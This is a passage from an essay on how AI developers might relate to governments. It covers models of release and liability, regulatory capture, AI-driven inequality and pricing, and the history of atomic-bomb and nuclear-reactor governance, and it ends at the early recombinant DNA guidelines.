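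A charge of more than 8.2 on immediate wide release would have changed the decision, but only if it had been in force from the start. This supports giving regulators powers in advance, as Kornbluh's default rules would. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, similarly argues that deep uncertainty is a reason to build the capacity to govern now.

Courts could also make the firm pay for harm after it occurs. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans models a choice between two lines of research and finds that liability for harm outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. In the example, a firm that expected to pay for more than about 56% of the harm would choose the trial. But if the firm's only assets are its earnings from the product, it can lose at most 20 after a disaster. Even if it were legally liable for all the harm, it would value wide release at 16 and the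 trial at 9.6, so it would still choose wide release.

The example also assumes that the trial reveals every dangerous product. If it missed half of them, the trial would be worth 0 to society, no better than immediate release. Nobody has measured how often limited use of an AI model would reveal its most serious harms, so the case for a trial depends partly on a guess.

The firm could run the trial voluntarily, without waiting for a law, and give up the 8.2. If it says the decision belongs to the legislature but releases the product in the meantime, the result is the same as if it had never mentioned the legislature. A competitor could still spoil a voluntary trial by releasing something similar.

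### Who pays for influence

A legislature that regulates in time may still favor the industry over the public. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries use the state's power to raise their own profits. He wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture.

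Stigler's explanation depends on how gains and losses are distributed. By his figures, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 for each American, which was too little to justify studying oil policy or organising against it. The refiners shared a benefit large enough to pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions. Stigler argued that the industry wanted quotas rather than a direct subsidy of $2.5 billion, which would have been worth as much to it, because new refiners could claim a share of a subsidy. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of rivals.

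Even a worthwhile safety rule can have this effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the examples of drug trials, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, and the American banking rules of 2010, whose costs drove many small banks out of business. An AI company that asks for compulsory testing may sincerely want safer models and also benefit when smaller rivals can't afford the tests. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and so increased the technology industry's interest in capture. That interest doesn't show that the industry has achieved capture, and how the companies have lobbied is a separate question.

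Stigler's own evidence was thin. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler's Economic Theory of Regulation* points out that he offered only two brief case studies, on trucking and occupational licences, with very basic statistics. In the trucking study, states tended to allow heavier trucks where railways had less reason to fear their competition, as his theory implies. But states with better roads also tended to allow heavier trucks, as a government trying to protect its highways would. In a retrospective assessment of Stigler's article, Carrigan and Coglianese object that he did not rule out the public interest as an explanation and did not distinguish legislators from regulatory agencies.

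The theory is also poor at explaining why regulation begins and ends. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman observes that industries have often resisted new regulation, including the labour laws of the 1930s and the social regulation of the 1970s. In 1971, while in government, he worked on a plan to open American freight transport to more competition. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the White House to drop it because nearly every member of Congress had truckers and a branch of their union in the district. As president a few years later, Ford made the same reform his economic advisers' highest priority, and Congress soon enacted every item. Peltzman attributes the change to inflation and the growing cost of rescuing bankrupt railways. So a well-organised industry can lose, though in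 this case it took an economic crisis.

A weaker claim survives these criticisms. Once a regulator exists, the industry it oversees will always get a hearing, and other groups will get one only if they organise. Moss and Carpenter, who edited a volume of research on preventing capture, conclude that the extent of capture varies and that the older, more extreme diagnoses no longer have compelling evidence. A developer therefore can't cite capture as a general excuse for ignoring regulators.

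For AI, the theory gives different results for accidents and job losses. A small chance of catastrophe is about as widely spread as a loss can be, since everyone bears a little of it and nobody can point to a personal injury beforehand. A bookkeeper about to lose a career has a great deal at stake. The truckers' success in 1971 shows that workers with that much to lose can be formidable, but the truckers had a union and still had their jobs. Workers who lose their jobs one office at a time may find it much harder to organise.

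### Inequality and the power to correct it

Capture theory takes the distribution of wealth as given, whereas Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, consider how AI could change it. They argue that AI could lower the value of many people's work and concentrate the gains. They also argue that high inequality weakens democracy by giving elites more influence and by feeding corruption, populism and public discontent. A weaker democracy is then less able to reduce inequality, so each problem makes the other worse. In a 2024 summary of the argument, they warn that a sudden shock, such as large-scale job loss, could speed up this process and leave society in a new equilibrium where ordinary citizens have much less say.

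How much this matters depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose each extra unit of inequality weakens democracy enough to produce another half unit of inequality. An initial increase of 1 would then grow to 2 (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ...). If each unit produced only a tenth of a unit more, the total would be about 1.1, and the political effect would matter little. If each unit produced a whole unit or more, inequality would keep rising until something else stopped it. Nobody has measured the strength of this feedback for AI, and Bell and Korinek say only that AI "may" set off such a loop. Studies of which groups get the policies they want can test one part of the loop, the link from wealth to political influence.

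The feedback could also work in the other direction, with stronger democratic institutions reducing inequality. Bell and Korinek recommend stronger unions, tax codes that don't favour software over staff, enforcement of competition law, and limits on the political influence of wealth. Most of these need legislation, and if the loop is real, legislation gets harder to pass the longer a country waits. A developer who leaves distribution to governments is relying on them to act early, when the losses may still look too small to justify action.

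Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a more extreme possibility, in which elites no longer need other people's labour. He argues that throughout history the wealthy and powerful have depended on others to work, invent and fight. He attributes the welfare state partly to elites' fear of socialist revolution in industrial societies. If machines could do the work and the fighting, elites would have reason to dismantle public education and no reason to support a basic income.

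Governments spend heavily on pensioners even though few employers need their labour, which is hard to reconcile with this view. One reason for the spending is that pensioners vote. Carvalho could reply that elections might not survive once the powerful no longer depended on the population. But that further prediction is untested, because no modern country has been able to do without most of its workers. He presents the scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very serious consequences. It is a reason to protect voting rights and the courts before AI can replace most labour, but it isn't evidence that governments will abandon people who lose their jobs in the next few years.

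### What a developer can do through its prices

If governments do little, an AI company might try to protect workers itself. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) ask how such a company should set its prices if it cares about more than profit. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In their model, a single company sells an AI that does the same work as people in an occupation. A low price gives customers cheaper services but pushes down the pay of the people who compete with the AI.

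A company that cares only about profit follows Lerner's rule, which sets its margin according to how readily customers go elsewhere. Lehr and Restrepo add a term for its other motives:

(P − MC)/P = M/ε

P is the price, MC is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The company maximises profit when M = 1 and sells at MC when M = 0. Concern for the public's total welfare lowers M, while concern about disrupting people's working lives raises it, as does concern about inequality if the AI competes mainly with poorer workers. When ε is 3, for example, a profit-maximising company sets its price 50% above MC, while one with M = 0.5 sets it 20% above.

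Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 American occupations, assuming for each that an AI could do the work at half the current cost. In the model, workers and the AI sell the same service at the same price, so each markup also implies a level of pay for workers.

| Aim of whoever sets the price | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run | Pay in a low-wage occupation at launch, compared with before |
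|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 50% | about 66% |
| Profit and total public benefit | 15% | 20% | about 58% |
| Profit, public benefit, equality and stable work | 33% | 20% | about 67% |
| A government planner with similar social aims | 7% | 0% | about 54% |

They conclude that a socially minded company with great market power should usually charge less than the most profitable price, except perhaps at the start, when workers have had no time to adjust. The benefit to customers outweighs the effect on inequality, partly because low-paid workers don't all live in poor households. The average cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income. They also argue against taxing AI in this situation, because a monopolist's high price already slows the spread of AI.

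This seems to conflict with Acemoglu and Lensman, who find that adoption is too fast and recommend taxing it, but the two models address different problems. Lehr and Restrepo leave out catastrophic risks and assume a monopolist that sells too little, while Acemoglu and Lensman assume firms that ignore part of the damage they cause. A company with great market power and a dangerous product would have reasons to lower its price and to delay its release, and neither model shows which should prevail.

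Lehr and Restrepo's numbers also depend on what they assume the company values. They assume it would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of benefit for the public, or to raise an average displaced worker's pay by $2. They base its concern for poorer households on the American tax system. They write that they can't know what is in the "minds or hearts" of AI companies' chief executives. They also assume that affected workers leave their occupation at 4% a year, so half would still be there after 17 years. In the model, these workers accept lower pay but never go without work, whereas many people whose employers replace them with software will lose all their earnings for a time.

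The assumption of a single seller may matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell competing models, which already pushes prices towards cost. Lehr and Restrepo find that competition weakens the case for cutting prices and makes concern for workers the main reason to depart from the market price. But a company that raised its price alone would lose customers to its rivals and protect few jobs. A tax on all sellers would avoid this problem, so their objection to taxing AI is weaker where competition is strong.

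Even a monopolist could do little for workers through its prices. Under the company's most protective plan in the table, pay in the affected occupation still falls by about a third at launch, almost the same drop as when the company cares only about profit. If the AI could do the work at a fifth of the current cost, concern for workers would barely change the price. Lehr and Restrepo show that the more a government redistributes through taxes, the less a company needs to hold back for workers' sake. Without that redistribution, low prices may still do more good than harm overall, but the cashier whose pay has fallen may not receive any of the benefit.

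## How atomic scientists left the bomb to government, and what followed

Physicists tried to control nuclear research themselves before they turned to government. In the spring of 1939 Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, asked his colleagues to stop publishing their fission results. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, physicists who wanted credit for their discoveries refused. Some journals later agreed to hold papers back, but Soviet physicists noticed fewer fission papers in the *Physical Review* and took this as confirmation that fission could make a weapon.

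In August 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of atomic bombs, and Albert Einstein signed it. From 1942 the US Army ran the work as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the American bomb was still untested, and they had to consider whether their country should use it against Japan and whether they had any right to a say in the decision.

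### The dispute of 1945

In June seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, to argue against a surprise attack. *The "Franck Report"* (Franck, Hughes, Szilard and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could keep its monopoly for only a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science and Russia probably had uranium. It added that a larger stock of bombs would not stop an enemy from striking first. Safety would therefore depend on an international agreement, which would require trust, and other countries would be unlikely to trust a nation that had built such an indiscriminate weapon in secret and used it without warning.

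The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might later use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved. Polls had found that Americans opposed using poison gas even to speed up victory, and Franck's group thought they might feel the same about atomic bombs if they knew what the bombs did. But if an agreement looked unlikely, the group thought that even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race sooner. Delaying the demonstration would also have kept American voters ignorant of the bomb for longer.

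The group's technical forecast was good. It expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The seven scientists claimed no authority over policy and wanted the country's highest political leaders to decide. But they believed that people who knew of a danger hidden from everyone else had a duty to warn those leaders and suggest what to do.

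Stimson already had a secret advisory body, the Interim Committee, with a Scientific Panel of four physicists: J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. On 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, and inviting suggestions for cooperation. They closed by writing that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems of atomic power.

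The panel's advice, which the government had requested, went well beyond physics. Whether an explosion in a desert would persuade Japan's leaders to surrender was a political judgement, and so was the panel's view that military use might improve international relations. Advisers can leave the decision to someone else, and the panel's disclaimer would have suited a report on the size of the explosion. But the panel attached it to a recommendation to bomb Japan, which let it influence the decision while denying that it had any special qualification to make it.

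The scientists were also partly responsible for the lack of an alternative. In *Martian perspectives*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) notes that the Manhattan Project put enormous effort into making its bombs deadlier and none into working out how to use one to end the war without bloodshed. Officials who leave technical work to developers can choose only among the options that developers have prepared. The government also did not take all of the panel's advice. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Harry Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

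Szilard meanwhile organised a petition. His first version opposed using the bomb on moral grounds, but the final one was more moderate. In it, he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding (Szilard, 1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, 17 July). In a covering letter to colleagues at other sites, Szilard argued that the public's ignorance increased the scientists' responsibility, since nobody else could form an opinion (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*).

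Edward Teller, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, drew the opposite conclusion in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945). He wrote that the accident of having built the bomb should not give scientists a voice in its use. He argued that this responsibility "must in the end be shifted to the people as a whole", which required making the facts known. He felt entitled to campaign only against secrecy, and he expected the government to lift it once the military situation allowed. He suggested that using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to inform people.

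Teller's argument works for decisions that people make after they know the facts, but not for the first use of a secret weapon, because the people could not take responsibility for a choice they had never heard of. His silence left that choice with the few officials who already had it. Informing the public by bombing a city also removes the option of not bombing it, which the public might have preferred. Altman's iterative deployment has a much milder form of the same weakness.

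Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition by saying that scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure. In his memoirs, which Wellerstein quotes, he concluded that Szilard had been right about the scientists' special responsibility and Oppenheimer about their ignorance of politics. He added that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to Truman. Teller's recollections need some caution, because he sometimes claimed to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, which his letter contradicts. But his last suggestion is a good one, because scientists who felt unfit to choose between bombing a city and a demonstration could still have made a demonstration practical.

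### Who knew enough to decide

Szilard's petition never reached Truman. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) traces its route. Groves insisted that it go through official channels, so Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves. Groves did not forward it to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. At the project's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, the military stopped people from circulating it on the grounds that it implied the project had a usable weapon.

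Truman might well have ignored the petition. James Byrnes, whom he was about to make secretary of state, had already refused to pass on a memorandum from Szilard, and one Los Alamos chemist who sympathised with the petition thought the military had decided long before. The petition's fate is therefore better evidence of whether scientists could inform the president than of whether he would have listened.

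The public had no chance to hear about the bomb before it was used. The army divided the work so finely that many of the project's employees didn't know they were making a bomb. Congress supplied about $2 billion, but only a handful of its leaders knew what most of the money was for. Truman learned the details only after Roosevelt died in April 1945. Voters first heard of the weapon on 6 August, when Truman announced that the United States had dropped it on Hiroshima.

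The scientists who deferred to government in 1945 left the decision to a president and a small group of officials and advisers, not to an informed electorate or legislature. The president had lawful authority to command the armed forces, and a public debate would have alerted Japan and the Soviet Union. But because so few people were involved, the scientists' experience can't show how well democratic institutions decide whether to use a dangerous technology for the first time. It does show that when secrecy prevents the people from making a choice, a developer's claim to be leaving it to them can be meaningless.

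### Civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could take their case to the public. Their first opportunity came with the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department and the Interim Committee had begun preparing during the war. It would have put all atomic materials, plants, patents and technical information under a commission whose full-time administrator could, in some circumstances, be a military officer. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, anyone who broke its security rules would have risked ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

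Truman urged Congress to pass the bill quickly in October 1945, and its House sponsor allowed one day of hearings. Szilard and others went to Washington to protest. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says they formed a federation, with one small office and one secretary, and won support from groups including the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation. Scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge objected that the proposed commission could use its own secrecy rules to hide from criticism. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that autumn that some scientists talked of breaking the army's security regulations to force a showdown.

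The sponsor agreed to a second day of hearings, a senator held up the bill with a procedural manoeuvre, and Truman withdrew his support. A special Senate committee then spent most of November and December learning the physics, with Manhattan Project scientist Edward Condon as its adviser. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a new bill, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It transferred the army's atomic plants and laboratories to a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with five civilian members. The military got a liaison committee, and the president could order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

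This is a good result for developers who rely on political institutions. Officials had drafted a bill in secret, and Congress replaced it within ten months, after scientists explained its faults in public. But the campaign succeeded partly because the scientists were famous and the public was frightened of another war. The scientists also had their own interest in opposing the bill, since its secrecy rules threatened their research. Developers of a less frightening technology might not be listened to in the same way.

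The scientists were divided over the May-Johnson bill. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. All three had been on the panel that in June had disclaimed any special competence. If every scientist had followed them, Congress might have passed the bill largely as written. The scientists who fought it still deferred to government, because they lobbied for a different law and accepted the one they got.

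Civilian control of the weapons has lasted, but in a narrow form. During the 1950s the government moved most finished weapons into military custody, which Groves had wanted from the start. The power to order their use has stayed with the president since August 1945, when Truman forbade any further atomic attack without his express authority. The president doesn't need approval from Congress or a court to give such an order, so civilian control depends on one elected official.

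### International control and the spread of weapons

The Franck group had suggested two ways to control the bomb internationally. Governments could ration uranium ore, which would be simple but would also prevent nuclear power. Or they could allow unlimited production and keep a strict account of every pound of uranium mined. In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by a committee that included Oppenheimer, proposed something more ambitious.

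A new United Nations authority would own and run the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for making bomb material. It would supply fuel to national power stations, inspect them, and do its own research, including on weapons. One advantage of owning the plants was that inspectors wouldn't have to guess at a government's intentions, because the fact that a country had begun to mine or enrich uranium for itself would be enough of a warning.

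BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints Zaidi and Dafoe's explanation of why people took such a radical plan seriously. Many expected atomic bombs to destroy cities in any future major war, and they had just lived through a war that ordinary diplomacy had failed to prevent. Scientists also lent the plan their new prestige. This explanation complicates the Franck group's prediction that a surprise attack would spoil the chance of an agreement. The attack may have increased Soviet mistrust, but the destruction of two cities was also part of why people in the West considered giving up so much national control.

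Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb and destroy existing ones first, then arrange controls. In December the United Nations' atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

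The dispute over timing was a real obstacle. The American plan required Soviet leaders to open their country to inspectors while only the United States had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, Americans would have had to disarm with no means of checking whether anyone else was building a bomb. But Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, so he might have refused any plan that stopped him from finishing it. Zaidi and Dafoe also say that muddled policymaking, secrecy and security worries weakened support for international control. The Franck group had written that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire, could prevent an agreement, which was probably too hopeful about what Stalin wanted.

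The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons did not take effect until 1970, 25 years after the first bomb. By then six countries had nuclear weapons. Only three of today's nine nuclear states acquired them later, a much better result than Kennedy had feared. Rosenthal and Stern's *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, which BlueDot Impact excerpts, notes that three former Soviet republics gave up the weapons they had inherited. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency now keep accounts of nuclear material in many countries, much as the Franck group had suggested.

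These inspections are only part of the explanation. American allies such as Japan had less need for a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them, and export controls made bombs harder to build. Libya violated the treaty by pursuing a weapon before giving up. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and United Nations inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme only after Iraq had lost a war. North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, got the bomb anyway. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons fairly well, but partly by methods that, considered alone, would look like failures of an international agreement.

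Governments have done worse at limiting their own arsenals. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. Negotiation and the end of the Cold War greatly reduced that number, and in *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the total was 12,187 in January 2026. But about 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The United States and Russia have also abandoned several agreements that once restrained them, including a 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles.

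The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits informally for a year, and that the United States never formally replied. American officials wanted a new agreement that covered all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament negotiations, arguing that the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first. Russia said in February that it would still observe the old limits as long as the United States did, but either country could abandon them at any time.

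On 19 November the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), repeats the principle that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises talks on reducing nuclear risks. It has no numerical limits, inspections or timetable. Vladimir Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Franck group had warned in 1945 that no paper agreement would be enough without effective controls. Talks between the three largest nuclear powers could still lead to such controls, but had not by December 2026.

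### Open debate and the cost of dissent

The law that gave civilians control of atomic energy also kept much of the wartime secrecy. Categories of nuclear information were "born secret", or classified from the moment anyone thought of them until officials decided otherwise. The law allowed the death penalty for people who disclosed such information with intent to injure the United States. Teller had expected publicity to follow the war. People did learn that the bomb existed and what it could do, but they learned much less about how many bombs the government had or how it planned to use them.

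Secrecy also failed at its main purpose of keeping the bomb from the Soviet Union. Soviet spies had obtained important information during the war, Soviet scientists were capable of using it, and the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the biggest secret, that a bomb would work. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues that excessive secrecy may have accelerated the arms race, but this is hard to establish because nobody knows how fast the Soviet Union would have moved with more information. Secrecy more clearly harmed debate. The FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities pursued members of the scientists' federation, and officials often denied the members' lawyers the information they needed to answer the accusations.

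Szilard had told colleagues that signing his petition might displease the people in charge but would not endanger their lives or liberty. The army later compiled lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. The lists alone don't prove this, but few signers kept working on weapons after the war. Many could not get security clearances, and others did not want the work. Groves looked for evidence that Szilard had passed secrets to Britain and found none.

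Oppenheimer had kept to official channels, and he lost his position too. In 1949 he chaired an AEC advisory committee that opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman decided to go ahead, and Oppenheimer remained a government adviser. In December 1953 the AEC suspended his clearance, citing his past communist associations and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. After a closed hearing in the spring of 1954, a review board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The AEC's commissioners then voted four to one against restoring it.

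The case concerned Oppenheimer's conduct as well as his dissent. He admitted lying to security officers during the war about an approach from a friend with Soviet contacts, and the commissioners' majority opinion was based on his character and associations, not his advice. But the AEC had known most of this when it cleared him in 1947, before he opposed the hydrogen bomb. Teller, whom Oppenheimer had once discouraged from politics, testified that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. In 2022 the Department of Energy vacated the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules.

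American institutions treated the atomic scientists worst in restricting open debate, and the commission the scientists had lobbied for did some of the damage. Scientists were still able to warn the public in the 1950s about radioactive fallout from weapons tests, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests above ground and under water. But a developer that believes its role is to inform, while governments decide, needs institutions that let people bring unwelcome information. The atomic scientists often lacked that protection, especially those less famous than Szilard.

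### Reactor safety and the commission's two jobs

The 1946 Act gave the government a monopoly on material for reactors, which ruled out private nuclear power. In 1954 Congress opened the industry to companies and required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage nuclear power and to protect the public from it. The same commissioners who wanted electricity companies to order reactors therefore decided whether each reactor was safe enough to license. A strict safety decision could make their promotion of nuclear power look like a failure.

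The Atomic Energy Commission's conduct gave critics grounds for suspicion. In the mid-1960s a commission study found that a severe reactor accident could do far more damage than the commission had estimated in 1957, but the commission did not release the results until 1973. A federal court ruled in 1971 that the commission was failing to consider environmental harm as the law required. At public hearings the next year, engineers from the government's own laboratories described doubts about emergency cooling systems that the commission had played down. Congress had created much of the problem by making a single agency responsible for both the industry's growth and its safety, whereas in Stigler's theory of capture an industry acquires its regulator.

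Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, 20 years after giving it the conflicting jobs of promoting nuclear energy and regulating its safety. Licensing and safety standards went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) explains that Congress wanted to separate safety decisions from the politics and industry pressure that had harmed them. Another reason was the 1973 oil crisis, which led politicians to want an agency devoted to new sources of energy.

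The split did not make the NRC reliably strict. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and a presidential commission found serious faults in both the NRC and the plant's owner. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the owner postpone an inspection, partly to spare it the cost of an early shutdown.

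Even so, nobody outside a plant is known to have died from radiation released by an American commercial reactor. Regulation, sturdy buildings around the reactors, careful operators and luck probably all contributed, but serious accidents are too rare to show how much each did. Congress did recognise a badly designed institution and replace it before a catastrophe, which is more than the Collingridge dilemma might lead one to expect.

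By 2026 part of that repair had been reversed. Under the 1974 arrangement, a president could not dismiss an NRC commissioner merely over a policy disagreement. President Donald Trump fired one, Christopher Hanson, anyway, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove members of such agencies at will. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) lists the NRC among the other agencies the ruling covers.

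One can defend the ruling on democratic grounds. Voters elect the president, not the commissioners, so presidential control makes it clearer whom to blame for a bad decision. But a president may want new reactors before the next election, while an unsafe design may not cause an accident for decades. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that the United States has joined, also calls for an effective separation between bodies that regulate nuclear power and those that promote it.

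Trump's Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to speed up licensing and, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. That resembles the AEC's old double role, although the Department of Energy still does most of the promotion. In June, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended its autonomy, saying "independence does not mean isolation", but he also argued that rising demand for power required quicker licensing (Acharya, 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*).

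The changes so far are less drastic than the loss of independence might suggest. A rule the NRC completed in October lets companies support licence applications with test results from reactors that the Energy and War departments sponsor. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) notes that applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one. Ignoring good data would be wasteful, but more of the evidence will now come from a department whose job is to promote reactors.

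A second rule, which the NRC announced in November, changes the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent body of outside experts that reviews reactor hazards. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on significant safety issues, including those in "truly novel or noteworthy" designs. The committee's chairman supported the change. It could give the experts more time for the hardest problems, but fewer applications will get a second opinion at a time when the commissioners have lost their protection from political pressure.

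*The End of NRC Independence* argues that accidents are now more likely unless other people become more careful. No accident record from the new arrangement exists to test this prediction. The NRC still has a legal duty to ensure adequate protection of the public, and courts can overturn licences that violate it. But judges usually act after the agency has decided, and they know less about reactors than its engineers do. Insurers could charge careless operators more, though federal law limits how much the industry must pay after an accident.

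The essay's most useful warning for developers is its claim that the nuclear industry relied on a cautious regulator for so long that many companies lost the habits and training they needed to analyse risks themselves. If so, their reliance was reasonable while the regulator was strong but left them less able to protect the public once it weakened. A developer can accept a regulator's authority and still keep enough safety expertise to recognise when the regulator has approved something dangerous.

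## How rules for recombinant DNA were made

Unlike the atomic scientists, the biologists who learned to recombine DNA in the early 1970s didn't work in secret, so they could discuss the dangers openly before any accident happened. By 1973 they could cut DNA with an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends, attach frog DNA to a small loop of bacterial DNA called a plasmid, and put the result into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria copied the new DNA as they multiplied.

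The choice of bacterium was part of the problem, because strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Biologists feared that bacteria carrying new genes for antibiotic resistance, toxins or tumours could infect laboratory workers and spread from there, though nobody knew how likely that was.

### The moratorium of 1974

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to modify *E. coli* with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can turn human cells cancerous in the laboratory. Other scientists objected when they heard of the plan in 1971, and Berg called off the experiment early the next year. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, quotes the microbiologist Norton Zinder's explanation that most of the early researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular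 biology and didn't know the usual procedures for avoiding infection. The first warning therefore came from scientists in a neighbouring field rather than from a regulator or the researchers doing the work.

In 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks. The academy turned to Berg, whose committee published an open letter in the journal *Science* in July 1974. The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American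 funder of medical research, to set up a group to study the hazards and write guidelines. It acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The moratorium went further than Szilard's attempt to delay papers on fission, because it stopped experiments, not just publication. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it. The committee had made it easier to accept by naming particular experiments and calling for an international meeting early the next year. NIH also paid for most of the research, so a scientist who ignored the request risked annoying the people who decided on grants.

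### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. Most participants agreed to resume the work under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that scientists plan containment as part of each experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk.

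| Level of risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from a cold-blooded animal into bacteria | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes droplets |
| Moderate | Putting unexamined DNA from a primate into bacteria | Gloves, inward airflow, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
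| High | Extending the antibiotic resistance of a highly virulent human pathogen | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

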